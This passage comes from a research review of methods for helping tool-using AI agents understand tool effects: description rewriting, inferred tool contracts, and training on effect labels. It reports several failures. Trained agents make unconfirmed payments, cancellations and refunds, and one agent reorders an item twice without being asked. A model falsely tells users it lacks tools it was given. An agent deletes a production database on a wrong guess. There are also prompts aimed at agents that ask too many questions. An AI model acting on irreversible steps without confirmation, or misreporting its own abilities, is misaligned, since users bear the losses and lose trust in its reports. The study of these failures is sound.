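The rewriter's main limitation is that its descriptions include guesses. The original description of Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is, reads "Get Walk Score", and the text for its `format` parameter comes from an unrelated film tool. The rewriter removed the film text and added that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which is true of any latitude. It also added that `bike` accepts only the value `1`, and changed an instruction to URL-encode the address into one not to. It had no record of a call to support these changes. For a tool that lists a player's trophies, it set a maximum of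 100 results, although the original gave only a default of 50.

Guo and colleagues present these as correct inferences, but they acknowledge that the rewriter may invent limits, and they haven't measured how often it does. In two categories of tools, they found that 94.2% of the rewritten descriptions restricted the values of a parameter, compared with 9.9% of the originals, but the 94.2% would include any false restrictions. If the rewriter gets a rule wrong, a description that was incomplete now contradicts the code, which may be worse because the agent no longer has a reason to check.

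The results may also not hold for tools with faulty schemas, because Guo and colleagues called the StableToolBench tools before the tests and corrected schemas that didn't match what the servers required. The rewriter changes only the text, so it can't add a missing list of accepted values to the schema, the repair that worked so well for the people search.

### Inferring contracts

Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, leave the description alone and give the harness a contract for each tool:

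c = (R, E, ρ, k)

Each tool's contract lists the facts that must be available before a call, the facts that the call makes available, a risk label (low, medium or high), and an optional cost estimate. Describing an action by its preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. The harness uses the contracts to show the agent only the tools that can run now and lead towards the goal. In earlier work, Babu and Iyer assumed that the contracts already existed. Contract2Tool has a language model infer them, then converts the model's wording into a fixed vocabulary and rejects invalid entries.

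Suppose a user wants to move a meeting. The tool that updates an event requires an event identifier. The documentation describes the calendar search as returning a list of events, so several models recorded its effect as "list of events". The harness then could not determine that searching would supply the identifier. A record of a successful search shows that it does, because the identifier is missing from the agent's state before the call and present after it.

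The researchers tested the method on 100 invented tools with handwritten contracts. They scored preconditions and effects with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the models, contracts based on documentation scored 1.00 for preconditions but only 0.77 for effects, below the 0.86 the models got from the tool's name alone. With both documentation and records of calls, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched the handwritten ones exactly.

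Risk was much harder to infer. The models chose the right label 63% of the time from the name alone and 67% with full documentation, so the extra text helped little. Risk is hard to infer partly because it depends on things outside the tool, such as what the user wants and what the organisation allows.

Babu and Iyer then tested four non-frontier models on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The models completed 77.5% of the tasks when they could see all 100 tools, 98.0% with the contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred, and 99.0% with the handwritten ones. The inferred contracts also cut the average number of tokens per task from 26,172 to 2,528.

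The 98% is weak evidence of how well the agents understood their tools, because with these contracts the harness showed exactly one tool at each step and the agent only had to fill in the arguments. The records of calls also came mostly from correct runs in the same test environment, and may have included the exact sequences the tasks required. A company's logs would have more gaps, and a tool's rarer effects might not appear in them.

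A wrong contract can hide a tool the agent needs or reveal one it shouldn't use yet. Babu and Iyer measured both errors by following the correct solution to each task and checking which tools the harness would show at each of the 283 steps. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation alone, the harness showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8%, and only a wrong tool in 8.1%. With Llama 3.3's contracts, it showed only a wrong tool in 39.6% of steps.

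If the harness offers the agent an empty list of tools, the agent stops, and somebody will probably notice. Offering only one tool,
when it is the wrong one, is more dangerous because the agent can only call it or give up. For example, if the contract for `delete_dataset` left out that a backup must exist, the harness could offer only the deletion before anyone had made a backup. The agent then couldn't choose the backup tool instead, even if its own model of the task was right.

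The experiments don't show how much harm this would do. The agents used only the best set of inferred contracts, and their tools returned simulated results, so a wrong risk label couldn't cause real harm. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things. Another reason to review them is that a contract can't record an effect missing from the fixed vocabulary, such as a hidden upload.

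### Training an agent on effects

Kovalenko and Redchych change the agent itself. Their EffectWorld, released in October 2026, is a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, email, a calendar and tasks. Each tool declares one of four effects, and each effect implies a rule:

| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
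| Read | Looks at data without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has been written in between |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected | Move a meeting | First read what it will change |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

This scheme classifies sending an email as destructive. MCP distinguishes destructive changes from additive ones, but it's unclear which category an email falls into. Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent and which records it reads and writes.

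These declarations let a program, the replay verifier, score a run without a human or a language model as judge. It loads a fresh copy of the starting data and repeats the agent's calls. Then it checks that the calls reached the goal and changed nothing else, and that the final answer contains the required facts. It also checks the order of the calls against the declared effects. A run fails if it includes a destructive call that the user hadn't confirmed, a repeated write that wasn't idempotent, or a write to something the agent hadn't read first.

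Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models on 5,976 correct runs from EffectWorld and about 15,000 examples from public collections. They tested Qwen3-4B on the nine kinds of task used in its training, a harder set that added eight new kinds and some distracting tools, and a simulated online shop whose tools it had never seen.

| Tasks | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
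| Familiar office tasks | 53% | 99% |
| Office tasks including unseen kinds | 52% | 81% |
| Unseen shop | 74% | 83% |

The middle row looks better than it should because it includes the familiar kinds. On the eight new kinds alone, average success rose only from 57% to about 60%. The trained model never asked which of two contacts with the same name the user meant, and it became more likely to reply to an email that didn't exist.

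Efficient tool calling carried over to the shop, where the model made fewer unnecessary calls than before and used about a third as many output tokens per task.

The habit of asking for confirmation carried over badly from the familiar tasks to the shop. On the familiar tasks, training removed nearly all of the 94 destructive calls that the original model had made without asking. In the shop, the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24 in 547 tasks. Trained versions of the model paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchase tasks. In one run, the agent bought the right item with the user's approval, then ordered it two more times when the user complained about the wording of its reply.

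The effect labels weren't visible to the model in that experiment, so Kovalenko and Redchych added them to the tool descriptions and retrained it. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the EffectWorld examples so that the model couldn't link asking for confirmation to particular tool names. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance. The share of purchase tasks completed properly rose from 32% to 50%, still below the original model's 75%.

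Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the habit is tied to the tools on which the model learned it. The training may also have removed some of the model's existing caution. The original model rarely asked before sending an email but usually asked before spending money, presumably because of its earlier training. Renaming every tool in every example would help separate these explanations, but nobody has done that yet.

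Other attempts to adjust the model's behaviour also had side effects. When the researchers added examples of declining requests that no available tool could handle, the model got better at declining them, but its unconfirmed calls in the shop rose to 64. A method that contrasted good and bad actions cut those calls to 5, but success in the shop fell to 67%, compared with 84% for a model that had the same extra training on good examples only.

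One early version of the model learned a false belief about whether its tools existed. About 780 of the public examples contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant had no access to a suitable tool. After training on them, the model made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests, and in 255 of these it told the user that it didn't have the tool it had just been given. Its scores on the office tasks did not reveal the problem. Filtering out the refusals fixed it but made the model more likely to call unsuitable tools. For example, when asked for an external rate of return, it used a tool for the internal one.

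The models in this study had at most 4 billion parameters, and the simulated user approved every proposal it recognised. The results are therefore a warning about teaching caution to small models by example and don't show how a frontier model would respond to the same labels.

### What developers advise and what anyone has measured

Guo and colleagues based the general guidelines in their experiment on Anthropic's published advice, then adjusted them according to how well agents performed. The gains of 2 to 11 points from those guidelines are therefore some evidence that this kind of advice works, at least for GPT-4.1, though they don't show which parts of it matter.

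| Advice | Who gives it | Measured evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain when to use the tool and what its limits are | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gains in Guo and colleagues' tests; mostly gains, but more steps, in Hasan and colleagues' |
| List the accepted values | OpenAI | Ended the silent failures on one parameter in Li and colleagues' test |
| Add example calls | Anthropic, for complex tools; OpenAI warns that examples may hurt reasoning models | Removing examples made no significant difference in Hasan and colleagues' tests |
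| Start with fewer than 20 tools | OpenAI, as a "soft suggestion" | Long lists lowered success in Guo and colleagues' tests, but they didn't test this threshold |
| Merge related operations into one tool | Anthropic | None in the guide |

Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools for creating, reviewing and merging a code change with one tool that has an `action` parameter, which leaves the agent with fewer tools to confuse. But the harmless review and the consequential merge would then share one MCP annotation, the label that describes a tool's effects. A developer who follows this advice should label the tool by its most dangerous action, or keep that action in a separate tool.

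OpenAI also recommends using ordinary code instead of the language model for decisions that code can make. For example, if the program already has the number of the order the user is viewing, the refund tool shouldn't require the agent to supply it, since the agent could get it wrong.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, after engineers refined its tool descriptions. It gives no score for the same model with the old descriptions, so the size of the effect is unknown, and the model is now old. Anthropic also found that Claude could improve tools written by the company's own experts, as measured on tasks held back from the process, but the rewrites could change the tools' code as well as their descriptions. Holding back tasks is the most useful part of the advice, because it lets developers measure whether a new description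 helps their own agent.

Developers may need to test their tool descriptions again when they change models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells them to treat that model as a new family and retune their tool descriptions, among other settings. Guo and colleagues found that descriptions rewritten with EasyTool, an older method, did worse than the originals on StableToolBench, which they attribute to EasyTool being designed for earlier models.

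Some of the newest guidance depends on agents already having an accurate model of their tools. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers prompts for when GPT-6 Astra stops to ask too many questions. One tells the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks or read-only actions. This rule is sensible if the agent knows which actions are reversible. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a stricter rule and still guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The guide also urges developers to audit their skills and other instruction files, because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to the contents of these files than earlier models were.

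### When the declared effect is false

The exchange tool discussed earlier sends orders straight to the market, although according to its description the user will confirm each one. Nobody has tried any of the three approaches on such a tool, but their designs suggest what would happen.

The rewriter corrects a tool's description by working from the existing one. It can fill a gap or remove text that plainly belongs to another tool, but it can't detect a false claim that sounds plausible, so it would probably repeat the claim in clearer words.

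Contract2Tool changes which tools the harness shows the agent, but doesn't correct the tool's description or the agent's understanding of it. A contract inferred from documentation would repeat the false claim that orders require confirmation. Records of real calls could expose the error if they showed orders going through without confirmation and the contract vocabulary had a term for that. Contract2Tool is therefore the only one of the three approaches that could be used to find the error from the tool's behaviour, but only after someone had placed those orders.

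Training on effects corrects how the agent uses a tool's description, so it depends most directly on the tool's label being accurate. A well-trained agent itself asks the user before calling a tool labeled "destructive", so the false promise does no harm. But if the label is "read", the agent has learned that it may call the tool without asking, and the call breaks none of the verifier's rules about confirmation. The verifier would still detect an unexpected change to its simulated data. On a live exchange, the agent would have no such copy to compare with, and the order would already have gone through. Someone has to compare the label with the code before the agent relies on it, as DCIChecker does for descriptions.
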